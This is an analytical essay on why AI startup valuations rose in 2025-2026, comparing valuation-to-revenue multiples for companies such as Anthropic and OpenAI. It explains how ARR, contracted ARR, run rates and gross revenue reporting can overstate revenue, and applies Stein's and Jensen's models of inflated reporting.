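| Chance of a payment after a period with one | 1/3 | 3/4 |
| Value of holding forever, after no payment | $1.33 | $1.45 |
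| Value of holding forever, after a payment | $1.22 | $1.91 |

Group 2 believes in streaks and values the share more highly than group 1 does in both situations, at $1.45 after a bad period and $1.91 after a good one. If those were the prices, group 1 could profit by buying after a bad period, holding the share until it paid its dollar, and then selling to group 2 for $1.91. Group 1 values that plan at $1.75, so it bids the price after a bad period up to at least that much.

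Group 2 can also buy to resell. If it buys after a good period, the share is worth $2.03 to it, because it can sell to group 1 for $1.75 when the streak ends. That raises what group 1 will pay, which in turn raises what group 2 will pay, until the price settles at about $1.85 after a bad period and $2.08 after a good one. The price after a bad period is then 27% above what anyone would pay to keep the share forever.

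Group 1 expects an event that group 2 will take as good news, even though group 1 doesn't expect a rich stream of payments. A venture fund might likewise buy into a startup whose long-term prospects it doubts, because it expects next year's revenue figure to impress a later investor. The fund and the founder then both have a reason to care about that figure, even if neither thinks it is a good measure of the business.

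The analogy has limits. Investors in the model can sell for cash in every period, while a venture fund usually gets only a higher paper value from the next round. Harrison and Kreps also assume that investors are indifferent to risk, have unlimited money and can't affect the business. They thought the ban on short sales mattered most, but that a weaker form of speculation would survive without it. Speculation disappears when only one period remains and nobody is left to resell to. A fund that expects an acquirer to study the company closely before the next round has less reason to pay a resale premium.

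### More money, higher prices

Prices can also rise because funds have more money to invest. This is difficult to establish because better startups would both attract more money and deserve higher prices. In *Money chasing deals?*, Gompers and Lerner (2000) tried to separate the two explanations using more than 4,000 venture investments made between 1987 and 1995. They compared valuations with inflows to venture funds, controlling for company characteristics and stock market prices.

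They also used money flowing into buyout funds, which purchase mature businesses, as a stand-in for investors' general appetite for private funds. That appetite has little to do with how promising startups are, so if it predicts startup valuations, the supply of money is probably raising them. The effect held in this test and was strongest in the states with the most venture activity. The valuation changes didn't appear related to how well the companies eventually did. When inflows doubled, valuations rose by roughly 7% to 21%.

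American startups raised $42 billion in Series A rounds between January and October 2026, 60% more than a year earlier, while the number of rounds stayed near its recent average of 1,200 a year. In *Series A funding has skyrocketed in 2026. Founders aren’t getting more chances* (Chittum, 2026), the investor Roseanne Wincek attributes the increase partly to the arrival of large funds, for which a $50 million cheque differs little from a $10 million one. She also says that startups now have to be further along to raise a Series A, and that staff and computing cost more. Investors are therefore paying part of the higher price for a more developed company.

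AI companies took 82.7% of the $515.8 billion invested in American startups in the first nine months of the year, according to Dominguez (2026) in *Global Venture Funding Hit $698B Through Q3 as Deal Count Fell 23%*. Business Today's *AI startups now make up nearly half of US venture capital market* (2026) reported that the median AI startup raising a Series A early in the year had a pre-money valuation 84% above that of its non-AI peers.

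Valuations of companies that sell computing for running AI models have risen much faster than the old estimate would suggest. Nexithon Technologies' *Fireworks AI Wants $40 Billion. Its Last Revenue Number Is From July* (2026), a post on an investment blog, tracks several of them. Modal's valuation went from $4.65 billion in May to $15.75 billion in October, a step-up of about 3.2. Fireworks was valued at $4 billion in October 2025 and $17.5 billion in July 2026, and by late October it was reportedly discussing $30 billion to $40 billion. Dina's *Baseten valuation could hit $30bn in a $2bn, two-price round* (2026) reported that Baseten's autumn round was set to more than double its June valuation.

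A 21% increase from a doubling of inflows can't explain a price that triples in five months. The 21% estimate is an average from a calmer period and may understate the effect when so much money goes into so few companies. Still, the obvious candidate to explain the rest of the increase is revenue. Baseten, for example, said in June that its revenue had grown twentyfold in a year.

### Testing the loop against revenue

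If earlier price increases were all that drove later ones, valuations would rise faster than the companies' businesses grew. A rough test is to divide each headline valuation by the yearly revenue the company reported at about the same time. Most of these revenue figures are run rates, which scale recent revenue up to a year, and companies calculate them differently. The figures for Anthropic and OpenAI come from Peterson (2026), *Is the business of frontier AI companies selling tokens?*, and those for the coding company Cognition come from Dina (2026), *Cognition weighs new funding round at a $70bn to $80bn valuation*.

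| Round | Headline valuation | Reported yearly revenue | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, September 2025 | $183 billion | Over $5 billion | At most 37 |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | $380 billion | $14 billion | 27 |
| Anthropic, May 2026 | $965 billion | Over $47 billion | At most 21 |
| OpenAI, March 2026 | $852 billion | About $24 billion | 36 |
| Fireworks, July 2026 | $17.5 billion | $1 billion | 17.5 |
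| Cognition, September 2026 | $48 billion | Almost $0.9 billion | About 53 |
| Aaru, December 2025 | $1 billion | Under $0.01 billion | Over 100 |

Anthropic's headline valuation rose just over fivefold in eight months. Part of that increase was new cash, but the two step-ups, of 1.9 and 2.4, imply that the share price rose about four and a half times. Reported revenue rose more than ninefold, so the ratio of valuation to revenue fell from about 37 to 21. If investors had kept paying 37 times revenue, the May valuation would have been about $1.7 trillion. This is strong evidence that Anthropic's price did not rise merely because it had risen before.

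The falling multiple isn't evidence that any of the three prices was right. Investors who pay 37 times revenue are paying in advance for growth, so the multiple should fall as that growth arrives. If the buyers of September 2025 had fully expected $47 billion in revenue by May, the price would barely have needed to move, and the multiple would have fallen to about 4. It fell only to 21 because investors had been surprised, or had become more hopeful about the years ahead, or both. The multiple would be the same whether they had good reason to raise the price or were just enthusiastic.

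Revenue may depend on earlier rounds. A company that raises money can buy more computing capacity, serve more customers and report more growth, which helps it raise again. Peterson notes that Anthropic's operating losses in 2025 exceeded $8 billion, on revenue of nearly $4.6 billion, so outside money paid for much of its expansion. Venture capital is meant to fund expansion, and this cycle does harm only if the new revenue can't eventually cover its costs. A falling revenue multiple doesn't show whether it can, because unprofitable revenue lowers the multiple as much as profitable revenue does.

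Peterson calculates how much future revenue would justify these prices. If investors want a 15% yearly return and a quarter of revenue eventually becomes free cash, Anthropic would need about $1.47 trillion of revenue in ten years to support its May valuation, and OpenAI would need $1.32 trillion to support its March one. If investors want only 10% and 40% of revenue becomes free cash, the figures fall to $386 billion and $347 billion. Doubling today's revenue in the calculation lowers the first pair of figures by only 2% to 3%. Current revenue therefore accounts for very little of each valuation and matters mainly as evidence about the future.

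OpenAI's multiple of 36 in March was well above Anthropic's two months later, though the two companies may count sales made through cloud partners differently. OpenAI gave no revenue figure when it announced a $300 billion valuation in March 2025, so there is no earlier multiple to compare. By October 2026 it was seeking a valuation of $1.43 trillion. PitchBook estimated its value at closer to $1 trillion, and its newsletter *Reflection, Decart keep AI M&A train rolling; new era for new energy* (2026) said closing the gap depended on OpenAI reaching a $70 billion run rate by the end of the year. The $1.43 trillion valuation is about 20 times that target.

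Smaller companies offer more support for the idea that one round's price pushes up the next. Cognition's valuation doubled in the 15 weeks before its September round while its run rate rose by about 83%, so its multiple rose slightly. Within weeks it had offers at $70 billion to $80 billion, or 78 to 89 times its September run rate. Fireworks was discussing a valuation of 30 to 40 times its July revenue. If it had kept growing fivefold a year, its run rate would have reached about $1.5 billion by late October, and the multiple would still have been 20 to 27, up from 17.5. Bidders may have seen better numbers in private, and early offers don't always become rounds.

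Some startups have no revenue from which to calculate a multiple. The research lab Mirendil raised a $1 billion Series A in November, and Chittum links it to a trend that Wincek described, in which founders with outstanding CVs raise huge rounds "with a deck and nothing else". Their first price doesn't depend on reported growth, which counts against the premise that growth sets the price of every round. Growth may still affect the next price. Ineffable Intelligence, which was first valued at $5.1 billion, would need yearly revenue of about $250 million to justify the same valuation at Anthropic's May multiple, unless its next investors are also willing to pay for promise alone.

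## The revenue figures that AI startups announce

An investor who pays 20 times revenue will pay $20 million more for a company that can count another $1 million as revenue. In audited accounts, a company must count revenue by accounting standards, which in the United States are generally accepted accounting principles (GAAP). Startups mostly announce other figures, which no standard defines. Two of the most popular, annual recurring revenue and annualized run-rate revenue, are both abbreviated as ARR.

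### One startup, many figures

Take an invented startup whose AI software reads documents for financial companies. On 31 December it has five kinds of business:

- Forty customers pay $5,000 a month each under one-year subscriptions, which they all signed or renewed during the year. Subscriptions brought in $200,000 in December but only $1.5 million over the year, because many customers joined partway through.
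- A bank is trying the software free for three months. It will then pay $600,000 a year unless it opts out.
- An insurer has signed a three-year contract that it can't cancel, and will pay $1 million a year from March.
- Other customers pay for each document. These usage fees came to $80,000 in December and $400,000 over the year.
- The startup resells access to another company's AI model and keeps 10% of what customers pay. They paid $150,000 in December and $1 million over the year.

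Recognised revenue is what a company has earned by delivering its product. If a customer pays $60,000 in advance for a year of service, the startup recognises $5,000 each month as it provides that service. The bank and the insurer add no recognised revenue yet.

Annual recurring revenue (ARR) is the yearly value of the paid subscriptions active on a given date. According to The Information, companies usually calculate it by multiplying the past month's subscription revenue by 12. ARR excludes usage fees because the customers who pay them haven't committed to spending anything the next month.

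Contracted ARR (CARR) also includes contracts that customers have signed but not started to pay for. TechCrunch's *How VCs and founders use inflated ‘ARR’ to crown AI startups* (2026) cites a 2021 definition by the venture firm Bessemer that requires the startup to subtract the revenue it expects to lose from customers who leave or buy less. Suppose this expected loss is $300,000 a year. A less careful founder might ignore it and count the bank as well.

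Run-rate revenue, unlike annual recurring revenue (ARR), includes income that may not recur. Bookings are the total value of the contracts customers signed in a period, however long those contracts last. Some companies calculate a run rate from recent bookings instead of recent revenue, according to Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*. Gross merchandise value (GMV) is the total customers spend through a marketplace or reseller, including the money that goes to the original seller.

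| Figure | Calculation | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Recognised revenue, past year | $1.5m + $0.4m + $0.1m of resale fees | $2.0 million |
| ARR | $200,000 × 12 | $2.4 million |
| CARR, after expected losses | $2.4m + $1.0m − $0.3m | $3.1 million |
| Run-rate revenue | ($200,000 + $80,000 + $15,000) × 12 | $3.54 million |
| CARR with the bank, ignoring losses | $2.4m + $1.0m + $0.6m | $4.0 million |
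| Bookings, past year | $2.4m + $3.0m | $5.4 million |
| GMV, past year | All the resold model access | $1.0 million |

A founder who wanted to announce a large figure could add together the subscriptions, the amounts for the insurer and the bank, twelve times December's usage fees, and twelve times December's resale at full value. Without including any invented customers, the total would be $6.76 million, more than three times the revenue in the accounts.

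Even a careful reader may not know which figure a company has announced, because founders also use ARR to mean "annualized run-rate revenue", as TechCrunch points out. The invented startup could truthfully report an ARR of either $2.4 million or $3.54 million. The press also mixes the two. In late September, Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that OpenAI's "annual recurring revenue" was nearing $70 billion, but the number was a run rate, and much of OpenAI's business is not subscriptions.

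### Why a run rate is higher than revenue

A growing company's run rate exceeds its past year's revenue even if it counts every dollar correctly. Suppose revenue grows by 10% a month and reaches $1 million in December. It was $909,000 in November, $826,000 in October, and so on back to about $350,000 in January. The twelve months add up to $7.5 million. December times 12 is $12 million, or 1.6 times as much. For a monthly growth rate g:

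run rate ÷ past year's revenue = 12g ÷ [(1 + g) × (1 − (1 + g)^−12)]

| Monthly growth | Run rate ÷ past year's revenue |
|---|---|
| 2% | 1.11 |
| 5% | 1.29 |
| 10% | 1.60 |
| 20% | 2.25 |

Anthropic's run rate was $9 billion at the end of 2025, according to *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* (Patience, 2026). That is about twice the $4.585 billion of revenue in its accounts for the year, as reported in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (Rijo, 2026). Steady growth of roughly 16% a month would produce the same gap.

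A run rate is a forecast of annual revenue that assumes monthly revenue stays constant. If the company in the example kept growing by 10% a month, it would take in $23.5 million over the next twelve months, almost double its run rate. If its revenue shrank by 5% a month instead, it would take in $8.7 million. A run rate is therefore too low for a company that keeps growing and too high for one whose revenue has peaked, and readers of the announcement have to guess which case applies.

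The result also depends on the period. Multiplying the last quarter by four instead of the last month by 12 would give the same company a run rate of $10.9 million. Some startups use a week or even a day, according to TechCrunch. An investor complained to Garfinkle (2025), in *Founders are using creative accounting to boost lofty ‘ARR’*, that founders at the startup accelerator Y Combinator annualise whatever they have in week nine of the programme. (Y Combinator didn't respond to Garfinkle.)

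Run rates based on short periods are especially unreliable in a seasonal business. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, said in early December 2026 that ChatGPT's advertising business had reached a $3 billion run rate after a spike on Cyber Monday, up from $2 billion before the holidays. *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (EconoTimes, 2026) questioned whether that pace would last. Shops advertise heavily in late November, so some of the extra $1 billion will probably be gone by January.

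### A subscription measure for products that aren't subscriptions

ARR caught on with companies that sold online software by subscription. According to Garfinkle, their customers usually paid a yearly price per user, few left, and 80% to 90% of signed contract value became ARR. Last month's subscriptions predicted next year's revenue well because customers had committed to the year and mostly renewed.

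AI companies often charge by usage instead, for example by the token, the small unit of text that a language model processes. About $13.1 billion of the $16.28 billion that Anthropic took in during the first half of 2026 came from business customers who pay by usage, according to *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026). Many of their contracts let them cut usage or leave with little or no notice.

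In the prospectus it filed in October for its planned stock market listing, Anthropic also reports its "remaining performance obligations", the value of signed contracts it has yet to fulfil. These came to about $10.8 billion at the end of June, less than its revenue in the previous three months. Anthropic has been trying to increase these obligations by offering cheaper tokens to customers who commit to a minimum spend for several years.

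Revenue can be dependable without a commitment, though. A company whose programmers use a model every day will probably use it next month, and usage pricing lets its spending grow without a new contract. Anthropic's first-half revenue, most of it from usage pricing, was 14 times that of a year earlier. If the invented startup's usage customers have come back every month for two years, an ARR that leaves them out is too low. However, usage pricing also lets those customers sharply reduce their spending without a new contract.

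Many AI customers are still experimenting, and six venture capitalists told Garfinkle that founders were counting pilots, one-off deals or contracts that hadn't started as recurring revenue. One was considering a defence startup whose founder claimed $325,000 in ARR. At the second meeting, the investor asked how the startup had won its big customer and learned that the contract was a two-week pilot. The founder said they had it "on good authority" that the customer would keep paying. Another investor described million-dollar-a-year contracts that customers could cancel after three months without giving a reason.

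Intel Capital's *Your AI Revenue is Not Recurrent* argues that customers are more likely to keep an AI tool after a pilot if they build it into something they sell, because the tool then brings in money directly. Companies often shelve tools meant to make their own staff more productive, since the benefit is hard to measure. Two startups with equal pilot revenue could therefore have very different revenue a year later.

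ARR also assumes that customers stay. Suppose the invented startup's subscribers paid by the month and could cancel at any time. If 1% of subscription revenue disappeared each month, the startup's $2.4 million of ARR would bring in $2.27 million over the next year without new sales. At 5% a month, it would bring in $1.84 million, and almost half of the original ARR would be gone by the end of the year. Revenue from new customers can hide such losses for a while.

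A very young company has no record of renewals to check. Garfinkle mentions Cluely, an AI tool advertised as a way to "cheat on everything", which claimed in the summer of 2025 to have doubled its ARR to $7 million in a week. Half of that revenue came from sales a few days old, so calling it annual and recurring meant predicting that new customers would keep paying.

### Gross and net revenue

AI developers sell much of their output through cloud providers such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft. When a customer spends $100 on a model this way, the developer may record either the full $100 (gross revenue) or only its share (net revenue). GAAP allows both methods, depending on whether the developer is the principal, which sells the product itself, or an agent in someone else's sale. The accounting professor Francine McKenna said in Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained* (2026)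 that the distinction has a lot to do with who controls the customer relationship and who is responsible for delivering the product.

Anthropic considers itself the principal, so it records the full $100 and, as Patience describes, lists the cloud provider's share under sales and marketing costs. OpenAI considers Microsoft the principal when customers buy OpenAI's models through Microsoft's cloud, so it records only what Microsoft passes on.

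If a customer pays $100 through a cloud provider that keeps $16, the developer reports either $100 of revenue and a $16 expense or $84 of revenue. Profit is the same either way, but an investor who pays 20 times revenue without adjusting for the difference would value the sale at $2,000 in the first case and $1,680 in the second.

This became a public issue on 8 October 2026, when the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had told prospective investors its annualised revenue was approaching $50 billion. Earlier reports had put it at $68 billion to $70 billion. *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (Mills, 2026) explained that the higher number included partners' sales in full because investors wanted a figure they could compare with Anthropic's.

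Technology shares fell even though OpenAI's customers were paying no less than before. According to *AI stocks crumble on report that OpenAI's annualized revenue is much lower* (Wheatley, 2026), the Nasdaq index lost 1.25% that day. Oracle, which has large contracts with OpenAI, lost 5.5%, and the computing supplier CoreWeave lost 8%. Oracle's and CoreWeave's shareholders had reason to care, because OpenAI can't pay its suppliers with money that Microsoft keeps. The $1.43 trillion valuation OpenAI was seeking that month was about 20 times its gross run rate, or 29 times its net run rate.

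Reporting net revenue would change Anthropic's figures much less. Reuters calculated in *OpenAI's September annualized revenue nears $50 billion, less than previously indicated* that Anthropic pays cloud partners about 16% of the revenue it earns through them, and that these sales made up half of its 2025 revenue. Subtracting the partners' share would therefore lower its total by about 8%. If the proportions still held in July 2026, its $65 billion run rate that month would fall to roughly $60 billion.

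OpenAI's total changes more because the company keeps much less of each sale through a partner, about 20% by Patience's estimate. At that rate, an $18 billion gap between its gross and net figures would mean partners were selling about $22.5 billion of its models a year, of which OpenAI received $4.5 billion.

The gross revenue comparison that investors asked for was thus less like-for-like than it looked, because it gave equal weight to a sale that left OpenAI with 20 cents and one that left Anthropic with 84. Net revenue better shows what each company has available for its costs, although those costs also depend on who pays for the computing behind each sale.

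A week later, Hindustan Times' *The AI boom is threatened by an epidemic of unreliable numbers* (2026) called the two companies' reported revenues "not really revenues at all". That is fair for run rates, which are projections, but too harsh on gross counting, which accounting standards permit if the company is the principal.

### The dispute over ARR

Garfinkle's September 2025 article drew on investors' complaints, but the loudest accusation came from a founder, Scott Stevenson of the legal AI startup Spellbook. *How AI Startups Hallucinate Their Revenue Metrics*, by lesbarclays, gives 17 April 2026 as the date Stevenson posted on X that contracted ARR was a "huge scam". He wrote that many AI startups were breaking revenue records with a dishonest metric, and that the world's biggest funds supported this and misled journalists.

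TechCrunch then interviewed more than a dozen founders, investors and startup finance specialists. They confirmed that inflated public figures were common and said that the main method was to report CARR as ARR. Several investors knew of a prominent startup that had announced more than $100 million in ARR when only a fraction of it came from customers who were already paying. A former employee of another company said that it had counted a year-long free pilot. The company's board knew this and that the customer could cancel before paying the full amount.

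One investor had seen companies whose CARR was 70% higher than their ARR. At that ratio, a company that announced its CARR of $100 million would have about $59 million in ARR.

A company that has just signed many customers will have a lot of contracts waiting to start, so a gap of that size doesn't prove inflation. Whether CARR is inflated depends on how many of those contracts eventually start. Suppose a startup has $100 million in ARR and $70 million in waiting contracts, for a CARR of $170 million. If 80% to 90% of the waiting revenue arrives, as it used to in subscription software, ARR will reach $156 million to $163 million, and the CARR was only 4% to 9% too high. If half arrives, ARR will reach $135 million, and the CARR was 26% too high. The investor who described the 70% gap expected a significant part of the contracted revenue never to arrive.

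CARR also has legitimate uses. The blog post *The Letter VCs Are Quietly Deleting from ARR*, which is otherwise very critical, accepts that hospitals or energy companies may take months or years to install a product after signing. A startup that sells to them has an ARR that reflects little of its recent sales, so it can reasonably report CARR beside ARR if it labels both.

The extent of the mislabelling is hard to judge, because many of TechCrunch's sources were anonymous and nobody has compared announced figures with contracts across a large sample of startups. The founders who criticised the practice on the record include Stevenson, Jack Newton of Clio and Ross McNairn of Wordsmith, who all sell legal software. They know their market well, but they also have a commercial interest in customers doubting their rivals' announcements.

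A week after Stevenson's post, Garry Tan, who runs Y Combinator, published a list of what founders may call revenue. *How Founders Should Talk About Revenue and Commitments* (Walker, 2026) sets it out. Under Tan's rules, unpaid pilots and non-binding letters of intent aren't revenue, and calling them revenue is lying. Usage fees are revenue but not recurring. A marketplace may count only its own cut of what customers spend. Contracted revenue from paid pilots is doubtful even as revenue if the customer hasn't paid yet, and founders should say exactly what it is. Only money that customers are invoiced for and pay every month or year counts as ARR.

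By that standard, the invented startup's ARR is $2.4 million, not the $6.76 million its founder announced. About four-fifths of Anthropic's revenue wouldn't count as recurring either, although Anthropic calls its headline metric run-rate revenue rather than ARR.

People define ARR differently, and not always to make their figures look better. Artificial Lawyer's *Legal Tech* (2026) argues that startups may be causing confusion unintentionally because the term has no agreed definition. It gives the example of a law firm that pays nothing at first but promises $1 million in the second or third year. Some founders count the $1 million as ARR and others don't. TechCrunch's article describes ARR as the yearly revenue from active customers under contract in one place and as the total value of signed sales in another.

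When a contract's price rises over time, people can honestly disagree about how much ARR it represents. Suppose a customer agrees to pay $100,000 in each of the first two years and $1 million in the third. The contract is worth $100,000 a year today, $400,000 a year on average and $1 million a year by the end. The first figure is the safest to report as ARR, and the last depends on the customer staying through a tenfold price rise.

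Defenders of startups add that professional investors don't rely on announcements. An employee told TechCrunch that a company's marketing claimed $50 million in ARR when the real figure was $42 million, but that its investors could see the correct number in the books. The investor in Garfinkle's story discovered the two-week pilot by asking an ordinary question. Artificial Lawyer also came across research suggesting that some venture capitalists don't believe startups' published ARR.

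This is a good defence against the charge that investors are being fooled, at least when they look closely. Garfinkle found that they don't always do so. A check before an investment may amount to an informal audit, but more often it relies on trust. The defence also doesn't apply to employees, customers and journalists, who see only the announcement, and founders may exaggerate a figure mainly to impress them.

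In late October, Chang (2026) reported in *AI startups face scrutiny over revenue metrics used to promote rapid growth* that founders and investors were still questioning whether startups clearly separate active business from contracts that haven't produced sales. Artificial Lawyer had suggested in April that companies publish both ARR and CARR. One legal technology company told the site that it already tracked both and that they differed by less than 5%. Publishing both would make little difference to that company, but a startup whose CARR is 70% higher than its ARR would have to show $59 million in ARR next to its $100 million in CARR.

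## Why founders inflate figures that investors discount

Professional investors know that startups inflate their figures. An investor who is told that a company has $100 million in ARR, but suspects the real number is $59 million, can base the valuation on $59 million. The founder would then gain nothing from the inflated figure and still face legal risk and a future disappointment.

In the model in Stein's *Efficient Capital Markets, Inefficient Firms* (1989), managers inflate profits at the company's expense even though investors guess exactly how much they inflate them and correct for it. Economists used to make the same argument about listed companies, that managers won't bother trying to fool investors who can't be systematically fooled, but Stein showed that this doesn't follow.

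### Stein's model

Managers in the model can raise this year's profit by "borrowing" from next year's, which then falls by more than this year's rose. For example, they might spend less on looking after clients, or raise prices that they had kept low to win market share. Investors see the profit but don't see how much of it was borrowed. The first dollar borrowed costs only a normal return, but each further dollar costs more because managers sacrifice the least valuable projects first.

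Investors use profits to forecast the future. Some of this year's profit will last and some is luck, so they give this year's figure a weight a and spread the rest over earlier years. Managers care about future profits but also about today's share price, because they expect to sell a fraction w of their shares at that price. If r is the return that shareholders require, managers keep borrowing until:

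next year's cost of the last dollar borrowed = [(1 + r) ÷ (1 − w)] × [1 + (w × a ÷ r)]

Suppose r is 10%. Managers who never sell (w = 0) stop when the last dollar costs $1.10, which is the right place to stop. If they expect to sell a fifth of their shares and investors put half the weight on the latest profit, they continue until the last dollar costs $2.75.

A company can raise this year's profit by pulling profit forward from next year, but this reduces next year's profit by more than it adds to this year's. Once the company does this every year, it reports less profit than if it had never started. Investors know this and adjust its reported profit upward by the difference.

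Managers can't stop inflating reported profit, because investors would take the drop for bad news and mark down the shares. Stein compares this to a prisoner's dilemma. Both sides would prefer that managers not inflate and investors not adjust, but then any single manager could gain by inflating.

### A simplified version for startups

The same trap fits into one funding round if we leave out Stein's repeated years and forecasting. Let q be the value of a startup's true growth and m the amount by which the founder inflates it, both in millions of dollars. Investors subtract the m they expect. Inflation later costs the company cm²/2, where c sets how fast the damage grows. The founder gives a weight w to the next round's price and the rest to the company's long-run value, and so maximises:

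w(q + m − expected m) + (1 − w)(q − cm²/2)

Another dollar of inflation adds w to the first part and takes (1 − w)cm from the second. The founder stops when the two are equal:

m = w ÷ [(1 − w)c]

The expected m has dropped out, because the founder can't change what investors already believe. With c = 1:

| Weight on the next round (w) | Inflation (m) | Cost to the company |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.03 |
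| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0.8 | 4 | 8 |

Take the last row and suppose that true growth is worth 10. The founder's payoff then depends on what investors expect:

| | Investors subtract nothing | Investors subtract 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Founder reports honestly | 10.0 | 6.8 |
| Founder inflates by 4 | 11.6 | 8.4 |

A founder gets 1.6 more by inflating the figures, whatever investors do, so investors expect it and the founder ends up with 8.4 instead of 10. Investors allow for the inflation and price the round correctly, but the company's long-run value still falls from 10 to 2.

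A high w causes most of the damage. Stein points out that a company with plenty of cash can ignore today's share price, while one that must sell new shares can't. A startup with a year's money left therefore has a higher w than one that covers its own costs. A distant exit also raises w, because the company must raise more rounds before anyone pays for its long-run value. In the table, increasing w from 0.2 to 0.8 multiplies the inflation by 16 and the cost by 256. Those multiples depend on the assumed cost formula, but inflation and its cost would increase with w under any formula with rising costs.

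Real investors don't know each founder's w. Suppose that half of founders have a w of 0.2 and half have a w of 0.8. Investors who can't tell them apart subtract the average inflation, about 2.1, from every founder's figure. The founders with a w of 0.2 added only 0.25, so they end up undervalued by almost 1.9. They in effect subsidise the others, who are overvalued by the same amount. Investors still pay the right price on average.

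Stein thought that startups might escape the problem. Investors can learn little from a biotechnology company's current profit about a drug it hasn't developed yet, so they give profit little weight and managers gain little by raising it. He quotes a joke among analysts of high-tech startups: "We don't worry about current earnings—until they turn positive." His argument holds for profit, but investors in AI startups put a lot of weight on revenue growth. The exception does seem to apply to research labs like Mirendil, at least until their first sales.

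Aghamolla, Fang and Fu (2026), in *The Signaling Role of Seemingly Myopic Investment Behavior*, offer a different explanation for the same behaviour. In their model, a shock hits a company's value and only its managers know whether the damage will last. If they know it is temporary, they cut investment to raise profits and show investors that the company is sound. The strongest companies don't need to, because investors already believe in them. If startups behave similarly, exaggeration should be most common among good but unproven companies, and the most sought-after ones could safely publish cautious figures.

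### Inflated reports and bought growth

A founder who wants a higher figure can count a free pilot as ARR, or can sell subscriptions for less than they cost to provide. Counting the pilot changes only the report, whereas selling below cost produces real, invoiced sales that no auditor would object to.

Suppose a startup spends $3 million on discounts and advertising to add $1 million of ARR. At 20 times ARR, this raises its valuation by $20 million. If the new customers bring in only $1.2 million more than they cost to serve before they leave, the company is $1.8 million poorer. If they stay for years and that margin reaches $5 million, the spending was a good investment. An investor who checks every contract will find $1 million of real ARR in both cases.

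Stein's model fits founders who buy growth better than founders who report false figures, because his managers make real sacrifices that outsiders can't identify. But his managers invest too little because investors watch profit, whereas a founder whose investors watch revenue will tend to spend too much. The founder's investors can see the total spending but not how much of it bought customers who will stay.

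This limits what stricter definitions of ARR can achieve. Garry Tan's rules would stop a founder from counting the free pilot, but not from spending $3 million to add $1 million of ARR. Some founders who can no longer inflate their reported ARR may buy growth instead, which could cost the company more than the exaggeration did.

### When the price is already too high

Shares are correctly priced in Stein's model, but Jensen (2005) considers shares that are priced far too high. He argues in *Agency Costs of Overvalued Equity* that this overvaluation almost inevitably leads managers to destroy part or all of the business.

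Jensen is writing about shares priced at two or even eleven times what they are worth. Managers can't deliver the results that would justify such a price, except by luck. At first they enjoy the publicity and the cheap capital. Once they realise that they can't keep up, they use the overpriced shares to buy other companies, spend heavily on projects that look like growth, and eventually manipulate the accounts. These actions delay an inevitable fall in the share price. Jensen guesses that Enron was worth about $30 billion when its market value peaked at $70 billion, and that its managers destroyed that underlying value while trying to defend the $40 billion of overvaluation.

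In the paper's 2004 version, Jensen gives an example closer to today's startups. The online toy shop eToys listed in May 1999, and on the first day its chief executive, Toby Lenk, had shares worth $850 million. Lenk told the finance chief, "This is bad. We're going to live to regret this." They still built capacity for $500 million of sales, but sales peaked at $200 million. The company filed for bankruptcy 21 months after listing.

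A private startup can get into the same position with one generous round. Suppose it raises money at a $1 billion valuation with $10 million of revenue. If the next investors will pay only 25 times revenue, it needs $40 million of revenue to avoid a down round (ignoring the new cash). A founder who can honestly reach $25 million has to accept a down round or come up with another $15 million of revenue.

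Jensen supports his theory with a study by Moeller, Schlingemann and Stulz of American acquisitions between 1998 and 2001. Buyers' shareholders lost $240 billion in the days around the announcements, compared with $4.2 billion in all of the 1980s. The buyers with the largest losses had unusually high valuations and paid mostly in shares. Jensen admits that the figures would also fit a more favorable explanation, in which these buyers' earlier acquisitions had created value. Overpaying with overpriced shares can benefit the buyer's original shareholders if the acquired company is worth more than the shares given for it.

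The theory also relies on hindsight. Enron and eToys look overvalued because they failed, and nobody cites a company as an example if its revenue outgrows its valuation, as Anthropic's did. A high price causes Jensen's problem only if managers can't deliver the performance to justify it, and often they don't know whether they can until they have tried.

Jensen's remedies are harder to apply to private companies. He argues that paying managers in shares makes things worse and that a takeover can't help because nobody profits from buying an overpriced company. He suggests that boards talk to short sellers, who have studied what is wrong with the business. Startups have almost no short sellers, so a board would have to ask the funds that declined to invest, and those funds have little reason to be frank. Jensen also wants managers to talk down a share price that has risen too far, and a founder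 can do something similar by taking a lower offer.

### Evidence from listed companies

Researchers have studied these pressures mainly in listed companies, which publish accounts. Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal (2005) surveyed finance executives at 401 companies and interviewed another 20 for *The economic implications of corporate financial reporting*. Of those surveyed, 78% said they would give up economic value for smooth earnings.

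The survey also asked what they might do, within accounting rules, if they were about to miss a quarterly profit target. Jensen reports that 80% would cut spending on areas such as research, advertising and maintenance, and over 55% would delay a new project even if that meant losing a little value. Almost 40% would book revenue this quarter instead of next if the rules allowed either.

Graham and colleagues found that executives preferred such real sacrifices to accounting adjustments, perhaps because the Enron scandal had made adjustments look suspicious. The researchers hadn't expected this preference, according to *Three of Four Financial Executives Willing to Sacrifice Shareholder Value*, a summary from Duke's Fuqua School of Business. The finding supports the worry that policing financial reports leads managers to distort the business instead.

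The executives' explanation sounds a lot like Stein's. Share prices can fall sharply when a company misses its target by a cent or two, because investors assume that most companies can "find the money" and that one that can't must have hidden problems. Many executives therefore thought that sacrificing some value was better than missing the target.

Only about one in ten of the people approached answered the survey. They described what they would be willing to do, which may not match what they did. The main results cover 312 listed companies, and the sample underrepresents startups. Among the executives, 159 ranked profit as the most important figure for outsiders, while 36 chose revenue.

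In *Earnings Management and the Long-Run Market Performance of Initial Public Offerings* (1998), Teoh, Welch and Wong looked for inflated profits in the accounts of 1,649 American companies that listed between 1980 and 1992. A company can record a sale before the customer pays, or set aside too little for customers who never will. Either raises profit without bringing in cash, and accountants call the difference between profit and cash accruals. Growing companies naturally have some, so the researchers estimated a normal level from the sales growth of other companies in the industry and treated anything above it as the managers' choice.

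They then sorted the companies into four equal groups by how aggressive their accounts were, and followed their shares for three years, starting a few months after the end of the financial year in which each company listed. The most aggressive group returned 9.5% and the most conservative returned 31.1%. Adjusting for overall market movements widened the gap to about 26 percentage points, and other methods gave gaps of roughly 15 to 30 points.

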